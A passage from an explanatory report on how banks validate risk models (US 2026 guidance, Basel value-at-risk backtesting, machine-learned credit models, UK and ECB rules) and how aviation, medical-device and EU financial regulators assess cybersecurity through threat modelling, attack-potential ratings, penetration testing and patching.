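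Each activity can catch problems that the others miss. A credit model built during a boom may pass five years of outcomes analysis, and only a reviewer who questions the design will ask what happens to its forecasts if unemployment doubles. A well-designed model may receive incomes in the wrong currency from another system, an error that would show up in the outcomes but not in the design documents.

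In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff overrule a model's output. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. The regulators also recommended benchmarking against other models, but warned banks not to take too much comfort from close agreement, which can also occur when models built on the same data share an error.

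All of this depends on what supervisors call effective challenge, which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The bank cannot rely on the model's users for this, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on the volume of loans has little reason to complain that the model forecasts too few defaults.

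### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance keeps the parts of validation but asks for less in several places.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Review each model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Reviewers generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
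| Serious deficiencies | Stop or tightly restrict use; reject the model if it cannot be fixed | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Judging the design | Includes comparison with alternative theories and published research | For some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than theory |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods generally, including some based on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or rule-based software without an underlying theory |

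The definition of model risk is narrower too. The 2011 version covered any adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 version covers only financial ones. A model that rejects good borrowers costs the bank some profit, but most of the harm falls on the applicants.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it unless they have significant exposure to model risk, for example because they use many complex models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which a later section discusses, but covers other learned models.

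The Federal Reserve and its partners state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same point by saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

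If a bank lends heavily using a credit model that nobody has tested, a supervisor could argue that lending on this scale without knowing the risk is unsafe, but could not criticise the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. Unsafe lending is harder to establish than a missed annual review, especially while borrowers are still repaying their loans.

### Backtesting a value-at-risk model

International rules are much more exact about models of trading losses. A bank's one-day value-at-risk (VaR) at 99% is the loss that, according to its model, it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If VaR is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million in one day, that day is an exception.

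The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the standards that bank supervisors from major economies agree on, requires a count of exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Each day, the bank compares VaR with its actual result and with the result it would have had if its positions had not changed since the previous evening. It must use whichever comparison gives more exceptions. If the bank cannot calculate a figure for a day, that day also counts as an exception. The IDx-DR trial was more lenient and left patients with incomplete gradings out of its main analysis.

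An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. The Basel rules divide the possible numbers of exceptions into three zones, each with a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

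| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (called yellow in older versions) | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show how well the zones separate good models from bad ones.

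| True share of days with an exception | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Below 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with three times the permitted rate of exceptions stays in the green zone in about 13% of years, and one with twice the permitted rate does so in 44%. The Committee rejected a single pass mark because a limit of five exceptions would fail one accurate model in nine, while a limit of ten would pass 78% of the models with three times the permitted rate. Four years of results would distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones better, but by then the bank would have different positions and probably a different model.

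The test counts exceptions but ignores their size. A bank that lost ten times its VaR on four days would still be in the green zone. The formula also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent, but they often cluster because a model is slow to react when markets become more volatile. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011 that banks check for clusters and also test other points of the loss distribution.

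The Basel Committee adds tests for each trading desk. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, it must calculate capital with a standard formula instead of its model. Another test compares the desk's daily profits calculated by the risk model with those calculated by the systems that value its positions. A desk fails if the rank correlation between the two is below 0.7, or if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is more than 12 percentage points. This test can reveal that the risk model omits something that affects the desk's profits, even if no large loss has happened yet.

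### What the extra capital pays for

The multiplier applies to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Another chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate it for a period of market stress. If this measure has averaged €100 million for a bank over the past 60 days, the bank needs about €150 million of capital in the green zone, €170 million after five exceptions and €200 million in the red zone, where the supervisor may also withdraw permission to use the model. Defaults, and risks with too few market prices to model, have separate capital requirements.

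According to the Basel Committee, the increase in the multiplier should be enough to bring a poor model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is 1.13 times the 98% loss, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. Market losses usually have fatter tails, meaning that extreme losses are more common. For one fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the loss figure would have to rise by 30%. The Committee says it took fat tails into account, but its increases are close to those that a normal distribution alone would require.

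The add-on is closer to a correction for understated losses than to a fine. Suppose a model understates every loss by 19%, so that with normally distributed losses the bank has an exception on 3% of days. Its risk measure would be €81 million where an accurate model would give €100 million. Its multiplier would average about 1.82, weighted by the chances of landing in each zone, so the capital requirement would be €147 million. With the accurate model, the multiplier would average 1.53 and the requirement would be €153 million. The bank would need slightly less capital with the worse model, so its incentive to improve has to come mainly from the supervisor's power to add further charges or withdraw permission to use the model.

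Even so, a bank can use a model that everyone knows is imperfect, because money from any source can cover a trading loss. The shareholders who provide the bank's capital have accepted that risk in return for profits. A hospital's insurer can compensate a patient who has lost her sight but cannot restore it. Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, but that margin only helps to prevent a failure and cannot make up for one afterwards, the way capital can make up for a loss.

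Capital protects a bank's depositors and other creditors, but it doesn't help an applicant who is refused a mortgage because of a faulty model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted holding extra capital as one way to allow for model risk, but warned that a bank might treat such caution as a reason not to improve the model.

### When models failed together, 2007–2009

Before the financial crisis, banks often estimated VaR from a few years of recent prices, and those years had been calm. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution and their typical size triples after a bank has calibrated its model. Losses then exceed the 99% VaR on about 22% of days, or 55 days a year. The backtest would expose the model quickly, but the multiplier can rise by at most a third, while the losses have tripled. (The rules at the time used multipliers of 3 to 4 on a ten-day VaR, so the largest possible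 increase was also a third.)

The Swiss bank UBS lost more than $18 billion in 2007 on investments linked to US mortgages. It told shareholders in 2008 that much of the loss came from the top-rated portions of mortgage securities. Its risk measures had relied on those ratings and had shown little risk. UBS raised new capital from private investors, and in October 2008 the Swiss government invested 6 billion francs.

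Many other banks had relied on similar price histories, the same few rating agencies, and the assumption that house prices would not fall across the whole US at once. Their models were therefore wrong at the same time. One bank in trouble can sell assets or raise money from healthier investors, but when many banks sell similar assets together, prices fall further and all of them lose more. Having separate banks offered less protection than it seemed to, much as having two flight computers does if the same overheating bay can disable both.

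The backtest made this worse by raising capital requirements after the losses had happened, which in a general crisis is when capital is hardest to find. Governments provided much of the missing capital, and the US Congress alone authorised $700 billion in October 2008. Capital had worked as a buffer against an error at one bank, but when many banks shared an error, much of the harm fell on taxpayers and on people who lost their jobs or homes.

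The current Basel rules address several of these weaknesses. The Basel Committee's chapter on capital requires a bank to base its expected shortfall on the 12 months that would have been worst for its present positions, using a record that goes back at least to 2007. The rules also limit how much a bank can assume that different kinds of losses will offset each other. Suppose a bank's expected shortfall is €100 million for interest rates and €100 million for share prices, but only €120 million when its model combines them. The bank must use €160 million, the average of €120 million and the simple sum of €200 million. If a risk has too little price data to model, the bank must use a stress scenario that its supervisor accepts or, if it has none, assume the largest possible loss.

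These rules cover a repeat of past crises better than a new kind of crisis. For losses from defaults in the trading portfolio, banks must hold enough capital to cover a loss that should be exceeded in only one year in 1,000. The Committee acknowledges that banks cannot check such a model directly by backtesting. By the 3/n bound, that would take about 3,000 years without a larger loss. Banks have to rely instead on stress tests and on analyses of how sensitive the results are to the assumptions, and the Committee insists that these go beyond past events.

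Basel standards take effect only through national or EU law. The EU is still moving from older market-risk rules to the current ones, and the European Central Bank's guide to internal models has a chapter for each, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions.

### A machine-learned credit model

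Suppose the bank trains a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will default within a year. Reviewers need to know whether the model ranks applicants correctly and whether its probabilities are right.

The usual ranking measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Banks often report the same information as a Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

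Calibration compares forecast and actual default rates. If the model gives 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default. If each loan is $10,000 and the bank recovers half the money after a default, it would expect to lose $1 million. If 400 borrowers default, it loses $2 million, even though the model may have ranked the borrowers perfectly by risk. A model that gives everybody the average default rate is well calibrated but doesn't help the bank choose between applicants.

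Calibration is hard to test because defaults are not independent. If they were, a group of 10,000 borrowers with a true default rate of 2% would have between about 170 and 230 defaults in 95% of years. But in a recession many people lose their jobs at once, so 400 defaults in one year may be consistent with a long-run average of 2%. Ten years of records on a million loans may include only one recession, and adding more loans from the same ten years would help little in predicting how the model will do in the next recession.

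#### Missing and late outcomes

The bank observes repayment only for people it lent to. Suppose 10,000 people applied in the past, and the old model accepted 7,000, of whom 210 defaulted. If the bank had lent to everyone, the default rate would have been between 2.1% (if all 3,000 rejected applicants had repaid) and 32.1% (if they had all defaulted). Collecting more records of accepted borrowers would not narrow this range.

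When a new model would accept people whom the old one rejected, the bank lacks data on how they would have repaid. It can assume that they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar scores, but the old model or a loan officer may have rejected them for a reason missing from the data. Credit bureau records may show how they repaid other lenders, but only for those who found another lender, and those loans were on different terms.

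Errors that nobody looks for do not appear in the measured performance, as with the eye disease that the clinic's classifier misses. The most direct solution for the bank is to lend to a random sample of people whom the model would reject. If 45 of 300 such loans defaulted, the bank would estimate a default rate of 15%, give or take about 4 percentage points. At $5,000 each, the defaults would cost $225,000, before counting any interest the bank earned.

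A bank also has to wait to see how loans turn out. It might build a model on loans from 2023, follow them until the end of 2024, validate the model in 2025 and start using it in January 2026. The last loans made that year will not complete their first 12 months until December 2027, when the bank will have been using the model for nearly two years. Most mortgage defaults may come even later.

The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that banks supplement long backtests with early warning measures over shorter periods. For example, a bank could count how many borrowers are a month late with a payment three months after taking out the loan. This gives earlier evidence of a serious error in the model, but some of those borrowers will catch up, and others who showed no early sign of trouble will default years later.

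#### Explanation in place of theory

A traditional credit model might use a dozen inputs, and its developers can give an economic reason for each. For example, high debt relative to income leaves less money for repayments if income falls. A learned model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no developer chose, so reviewers have no theory to assess. The Federal Reserve and its partners now accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical in such cases.

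One common method uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between an applicant's forecast and the average forecast among the inputs. Suppose the average forecast is 3% and one applicant's is 8%. The method might attribute 4 percentage points to recent missed payments and 2 to heavy credit card use, and subtract 1 for a long period in the same job.

Such an explanation shows how the model arrived at its forecast, but not whether the forecast is right. A good theory also gives a reason to expect a relationship to continue when conditions change. If the explanation shows that the model favours people who applied through a certain website, a reviewer could discover that the bank advertised there only during a boom, when few borrowers defaulted. The explanation would help to find this weakness, but the reviewer would need to know the business to recognise it. If two inputs overlap, such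 as income and rent, the method may also divide the effect between them in a way that has little meaning.

Comparing a model with a simpler one tests whether the added complexity is worth having. If a traditional model has an AUC of 0.78 and the learned model has 0.80, the learned model correctly ranks two more of every 100 pairs of one defaulting and one repaying borrower. On a large portfolio this could save a lot of money. But the reviewers should first check that the advantage holds in a period later than the training data, preferably one with worse economic conditions.

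### The UK and the euro area

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (May 2023), which took effect in May 2024. It applies to firms approved to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and reducing the remaining risk. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23 model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the principles apply to all types of model and risk, so a firm with this approval must also consider a lending model that it doesn't use to calculate capital.

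The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, which need its permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements for credit and market risk. Its July 2025 guide describes how it interprets the legal requirements for these models (ECB, 2025). A machine-learning model that only decides whom to lend to, without affecting the capital calculation, is outside the guide's main subject.

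The 2025 edition of the ECB's guide to internal models added a section on machine learning. Models must be adequately explainable, and their performance must justify their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). Management Solutions lists more specific expectations. Developers should record details such as random starting values and the order of the data, so that others can reproduce the model. Reviewers should check whether the results depend on chance in training, and test the model on borrowers and periods that the developers did not use. The bank should also assess its explanation tools at least once a year, because those tools can be models with their own limitations.

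| Document | Models covered | Force | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2026 | Most complex quantitative models, mainly at banks above $30 billion | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism | General principles, with interpretability or benchmarking where theory is less practical |
| PRA, SS1/23 | All models at firms with approval for internal capital models | Supervisory expectations | Same five principles |
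| ECB guide, 2025 | Internal models for capital requirements | Interprets binding law; the bank needs permission first | Detailed section of their own |

US and euro-area requirements differ less in legal force than they appear to. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, the ECB confirmed in 2026 that its publications create no obligations beyond the law and that departing from a guide should not by itself lead to a supervisory reaction. But supervisors can still refuse a euro-area bank permission to use a capital model that does not meet the legal requirements, and the bank must obtain approval again for material changes. The ECB (2026) introduced a faster procedure for those changes on 1 October. US capital rules also explicitly required validation when the 2011 guidance appeared. The difference is greatest for models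 that affect customers or profits without setting a capital requirement.

### Should the standards be enforceable?

The law firm Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* (2026) describes the new US guidance as more principles-based. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because banks use thousands of different models and an annual review that is sensible for one may be wasteful for another. Small banks seem to have treated the earlier guidance as stricter than it was. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agency had to clarify in 2025 that community banks did not need to validate their models every year.

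Detailed rules also become outdated. If US supervisors had decided in 2011 to require an economic theory for every input, banks might have been unable to use learned models that forecast defaults better. If every bank had to follow the same method, their models would be more likely to fail together, as they did in 2007.

An enforceable rule does not guarantee that a bank will find its own weaknesses either. Knight Capital was already subject to the market access rule in 2012, and its compliance staff thought the firm complied.

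The main argument against relying on principles is that it may weaken reviewers' position inside the bank. A reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model must persuade managers who may lose money by waiting. Under the old guidance, the reviewer could add that supervisors might criticise the bank. Now the managers can answer that supervisors will not, at least not for that reason alone. Reviewers can still make technical arguments, but they may have less of the standing that effective challenge requires, particularly in a boom, when the model's forecasts look good. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that risk estimates can become too optimistic in such periods and that validation is an important check on them.

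The exception for unsafe or unsound practices may not help soon enough. Supervisors can act before a bank has lost money, but they need grounds for calling the practice unsafe, and when a credit model's errors take a long time to appear, the clearest evidence is the defaults. If the losses exceed the bank's capital, deposit insurers or taxpayers may have to pay. The bank therefore has less reason to want accurate models than it would if it bore all the losses, and less still where the harm falls on applicants whom a model wrongly rejects.

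The guidance is only six months old, so it is too early to know how banks will respond. The OCC and its partners plan to request information on how banks use AI, which could lead to more specific expectations. A stricter standard for credit models would have to require particular work, as DO-178C does for aircraft software, because a new credit model has no daily outcomes to count as the VaR backtest does. Supervisors could, for example, make banks test a learned model on a past recession, or lend to a small random sample of the applicants it rejects.

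## How do the three industries show that a system is secure?

Manufacturers and banks state what an attacker might do, rate how hard each attack would be, put several barriers in the way, and have experts try to get past them. They also have to keep fixing the system while it is in use, because somebody may find a new weakness. Aviation and medical device regulators want most of this evidence before a product enters service. Financial authorities in the EU also make large banks hire people to attack their live systems.

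### Why security has no failure rate

Suppose a computer in an airliner crashes when it receives one particular message out of 4.3 billion possible ones. If it normally receives one random message a second, it will crash about once in 136 years. An attacker who buys the same computer second-hand can send it 10,000 messages a second and try them all within five days. The attacker can then crash that type of computer at will, in any aircraft that the message can reach. The 136-year figure was right for ordinary traffic, but it does not measure how long an attacker would need.

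Attackers also undermine redundancy, which relies on two channels rarely failing by chance on the same flight. One message can crash both channels if they run the same software. Even if the software differs, an attacker who knows a weakness in each channel can exploit both weaknesses together.

In principle, an analyst could still calculate a rate:

rate of harm = rate of attempted attacks × chance that an attempt succeeds

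But the chance of success can jump from almost zero to almost one when somebody discovers a method, and the number of attempts changes with politics, money and what other targets are available. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* says that reported cybersecurity incidents across US aviation fell from 562 in 2022 to 151 in 2024, then rose to 352 in 2025. These figures cover the whole sector, including airports and airline offices, and changes in reporting may explain some of the swing.

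A clean record is therefore weak evidence. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026), by the US Congress's auditors, found no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. The 3/n bound would give a low rate for this record, but only if future hours resembled past ones. They would no longer do so once somebody published a working attack.

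Rates are more useful for common attacks. A bank that sees thousands of card fraud attempts every week can forecast next month's losses fairly well, at least until criminals find a new technique.

### Rating the difficulty of an attack

When assessors have no failure rate to work with, they consider what an attacker would need. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, scores this by adding up points for five factors. The example below rates an attack that loads altered software into an aircraft computer, first for the person who discovers the method and then for someone who downloads a finished tool.

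| Factor | Discoverer | Points | Later attacker | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month | 4 | Up to a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 3 | Public information | 0 |
| Access to the product | Difficult | 10 | Difficult | 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | | 10 |

A total of 25 or more puts an attack beyond what the scheme expects even of attackers with "high" potential. A total of 10 puts it within reach of those with "enhanced-basic" potential, the second-lowest level. The attack is now much easier even though the aircraft's software has not changed, so manufacturers have to revise these ratings when new information appears.

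The example also shows why engineers use layers of protection. Publishing the tool removed every obstacle except access to the aircraft, which locked doors and vetted staff still restrict. Three layers that all relied on keeping the same document secret would have failed together.

These ratings are expert opinions, and experts can overlook an easier way in, which is the main reason for having people attack the real system. A successful attack disproves a claim that the system is secure, but a failed one shows only that those people did not get in with the time and tools they had.

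### Aviation: the airworthiness security process

Aircraft manufacturers usually follow a specification that RTCA publishes as DO-326A and EUROCAE publishes as ED-202A. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts it, along with companion documents on methods and on protecting aircraft in service, as one way to comply. The specified process deals with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", such as malware or a false software update.

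For the runway warning, engineers would first describe the security environment, including their assumptions, for example that the airline vets its mechanics. They would then list the assets worth protecting, such as the file that holds the classifier's parameters, and trace how an attacker could reach each one. The parameter file might travel from the manufacturer's server through the airline's network to a maintenance laptop, and then to the aircraft.

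Next, the engineers would work out how an attack could affect the flight. An altered file might make the classifier ignore trucks, so that pilots get no warning. The specification calls this a threat condition, the security counterpart of a failure condition, and engineers grade it by the same severity classes. They then assess the risk by combining the severity with the difficulty of the attack. If the risk is unacceptable, they add protection, such as a digital signature that the aircraft checks before it loads a file, and reassess the risk until every remaining risk is acceptable.

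Aviation security has no equivalent of the safety limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Instead, the system should have no identifiable vulnerabilities, or none that anyone can exploit to cause an unacceptable effect. What is acceptable also depends on the aircraft. A threat condition with a "major" effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, while EASA might accept the same risk on a large helicopter.

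Using the same severity classes lets safety and security engineers compare their results, but it can also mislead them, because the classes describe the effect on one aircraft and were designed for failures that happen at random. A safety assessment might class the loss of the runway warning as "major" because the pilot can usually see a truck on the runway. But an attacker could choose a foggy night, or disable the warning across a whole fleet on the same day.

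Manufacturers combine analysis, reviews, inspections and robustness tests to check the protection. EASA expects tests from an attacker's point of view only "when necessary". In the US, the manufacturer tests the protections on a prototype that has all its systems in place. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results.

Manufacturers must also write instructions for keeping the protection effective in service. Under FAA rules, an airline whose aircraft needs such measures must run a network security programme that covers access control, threat assessment and incident response. If the manufacturer learns of a threat that it did not foresee in its assessment, and the resulting risk is unacceptable, EASA expects it to promptly tell operators and the authority what to do.

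### The state of the aviation rules

The FAA still has no general regulation on aircraft cybersecurity. Since the Boeing 787 programme, it has relied on special conditions for individual designs. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed to replace these conditions with a standard requirement to identify, assess and mitigate security risks to large aeroplanes and their engines and propellers. The agency issued 68 sets of special conditions from 2013 to 2022 and warned that the criteria could differ from one project to the next.

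The proposal was not yet final in July 2026, according to GAO. On 1 June, the FAA published another set of special conditions, for new Honeywell equipment on the Boeing 757-200, and had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval (Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026)). The delay probably does little direct harm to security, because the proposed rule would mostly keep the requirements the FAA already imposes on each project.

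In 2020, EASA added general cybersecurity requirements to its certification specifications for large aeroplanes, small aeroplanes and helicopters. The FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for small aeroplanes and helicopters. The EU also requires aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety, under two regulations known together as Part-IS. These regulations have applied to aircraft manufacturers since October 2025 and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* explains how to meet them.

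All of these rules exclude some attacks. The FAA's definition of an electronic interaction excludes physical attacks and jamming, so it probably wouldn't cover the laser that dazzles the runway camera or the patterned tarpaulin. The definition also leaves gaps around the radio links that aircraft depend on. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate report from September, found that attackers could intercept or fake text messages between pilots and controllers because of weak authentication and encryption. An aircraft might pass its own security assessment and still receive, for example, a false message cancelling a clearance.

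### Medical devices: section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it applies to marketing submissions made since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The manufacturer must:

- give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
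- maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- supply patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials.

The current guidance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), broadly interprets the ability to connect to the internet. A USB port may be enough, even if the manufacturer did not intend it for internet access. The clinic's retina classifier could therefore be a cyber device, although its workstation has no network connection.

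A software bill of materials lists every software component in a device, including free and commercial code from other suppliers. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in thousands of products. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained it. A hospital with an up-to-date list can search for the component in minutes. The list does not show whether an attacker can reach the flaw in a particular device, so the manufacturer still has to investigate.

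FDA recommends that manufacturers build a threat model of the whole system, including update servers and hospital networks. They should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages on it. This assumption is stricter than the one in the aviation example, where mechanics are vetted, but it is reasonable because a manufacturer cannot know how well each customer runs its network. The manufacturer should also explain how the device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once.

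The guidance states that the likelihood of an attack can't be estimated from past data or models, so manufacturers instead rate exploitability (how easily an attacker could use a vulnerability) and consider it alongside the harm to patients. This differs from ISO 14971, which includes likelihood in its definition of risk.

Testers first check whether each of a medical device's security measures works. They also feed the device malformed inputs, scan it for known vulnerabilities, and check whether several small weaknesses add up to a serious one. In a penetration test, specialists try to break in. FDA asks for their report, including how long they spent, what methods they used and how independent they were of the developers.

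Section 524B is binding, unlike the guidance, but it doesn't require manufacturers to resubmit devices that were already on the market. Hospitals may keep those devices for ten years or more.

### A pacemaker with a security flaw

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters claimed that heart devices from St. Jude Medical were open to attack. It based the claim on work by the security company MedSec, and it had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. A year later, FDA issued a safety notice about St. Jude's pacemakers, by then Abbott products. An attacker near a patient could bypass the check on who was sending commands, then drain the battery or change the heart's pacing. About 465,000 people in the US had an affected pacemaker, and FDA knew of no attack on any of them.

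Abbott responded with new software, which a clinic could install in about three minutes by holding a programming device near the patient's chest. The FDA approved the software but published the risks of installing it, based on earlier updates. About 0.161% of those updates had been incomplete, so the pacemaker went back to its old software. Another 0.023% had lost the patient's settings, and 0.003% had left the device completely inoperable.

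If all 465,000 patients had the update, then at these rates about 750 updates would be incomplete, 107 pacemakers would lose their settings and 14 would stop working. Staff at a well-equipped clinic could probably treat a patient whose pacemaker stopped during the update, but a patient would be in much greater danger if an attacker disabled the pacemaker at home. The FDA and Abbott did not recommend removing the devices. They advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit, and suggested that doctors consider updating the pacemakers of patients who depended on them only where temporary pacing was available.

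In this case, Abbott could estimate the harm from the patch to three decimal places, but nobody could estimate the harm it would prevent, because there is no failure rate for security.

### Finance: attacking a live bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to manage risks from information technology, report major incidents, and control their dependence on suppliers such as cloud companies. Most must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year.

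Authorities select larger or more important firms for threat-led penetration testing, which normally takes place at least every three years. Specialists imitate real criminals or hostile states and attack the live systems that the firm uses to serve customers. Testing a copy would be safer, but it might miss the forgotten accounts, hurried staff and old connections that an intruder would exploit.

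A few people at the bank, the control team, plan the test and keep it secret from colleagues. The authority's test managers oversee it and approve the scope. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how, and the control team chooses at least three scenarios from that study. The attackers, the red team, then spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry them out. The bank's defenders, the blue team, do not know that the attack is a test.

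In a test of the bank in this report, the red team might play a criminal group that wants to send false payments. It could email a fake invoice to an accountant, take over her computer, and look for a route to the payment system. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it help, such as a password, so that the test also reaches the inner defences. The control team can stop the test if it endangers the service. Afterwards, both sides review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix what they found.

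Some firms may use their own staff as the red team, if the authority agrees, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must always use outsiders.

#### What the result shows

After the test, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the bank followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test. The attestation does not guarantee that the bank is secure, and a bank can receive one even if the red team reached the payment system.

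A failed attack is encouraging but limited evidence. Suppose the bank has a weakness that a skilled team would find in 12 weeks with a probability of 30%. The test would miss it 70% of the time. If ten criminal groups of similar skill each tried independently, the chance that at least one would find it is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Criminals can also spend longer than 12 weeks, and they can bribe or threaten staff, which a red team may not do. The bank will have changed many of its systems before the next test.

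Red teams are more useful when they succeed, because they then show which weaknesses an intruder can combine and how long the defenders take to notice. A bank that detects an intruder on the second day can often prevent serious harm even though its outer defences failed. A review of documents would not show whether its staff can do this.

### How the industries differ

| | Aviation | Medical devices (US) | Finance (EU) |
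|---|---|---|---|
| When firms produce most of the evidence | Before certification | Before sale, with a plan for monitoring afterwards | During operation, every year |
| Who attacks the system | The manufacturer's testers, when necessary | The manufacturer's testers or specialists it hires | Mostly outside specialists, on live systems under an authority's oversight |
| Who decides on a repair | The manufacturer for minor design changes, the authority for major ones | The manufacturer for most patches, FDA for some changes to high-risk devices | The bank |

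The differences partly reflect how much harm a test could do in each industry. A bank can reverse a test payment, but nobody would let a red team attack an airliner with passengers on board. In 2020, GAO recommended that the FAA consider periodic independent tests of avionics security in the fleet. The FAA did not agree, arguing that tests on aircraft in service could corrupt their systems and endanger flights. GAO then clarified that it meant tests the FAA could conduct safely. For example, an airline could make an aircraft available while it is out of service for maintenance and restore its software afterwards.

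Such tests would fill a gap, because a manufacturer's tests cover only the prototype as it was on the day of testing. A 2024 law partly fills this gap by requiring the FAA to write rules for regularly screening aircraft software for signs of compromise.

### Patching against re-approval

Security requires quick changes, but a safety approval applies to the version that engineers tested. If a manufacturer has to repeat months of work for every patch, the known weakness stays open for those months. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Some infected machines were scanners and other medical equipment, which hospitals often could not patch without the manufacturer.

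Patching too quickly can do as much damage as patching too slowly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and some banks' services stopped. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages.

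Releasing a patch in stages provides limited test evidence. If 1,000 computers install a patch without a crash, the 3/n bound puts the crash rate below 0.3%. To show that a pacemaker update disables fewer than 0.003% of devices, a manufacturer would need 100,000 updates without such a failure. By then, more than a fifth of Abbott's patients would have received the update.

FDA exempts most security patches from a new review. If a manufacturer changes a 510(k) device only to strengthen its security, and the change has no other effect on the device, the manufacturer generally does not need a new clearance, though it still has to test the patch. For the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, FDA may need to approve the change first. For a vulnerability that creates an uncontrolled risk, FDA's 2016 guidance sets a target of telling customers within 30 days and fixing the problem within 60.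 A manufacturer that meets both deadlines can avoid some reporting duties if it knows of no serious injuries or deaths and belongs to a group that shares information about threats.

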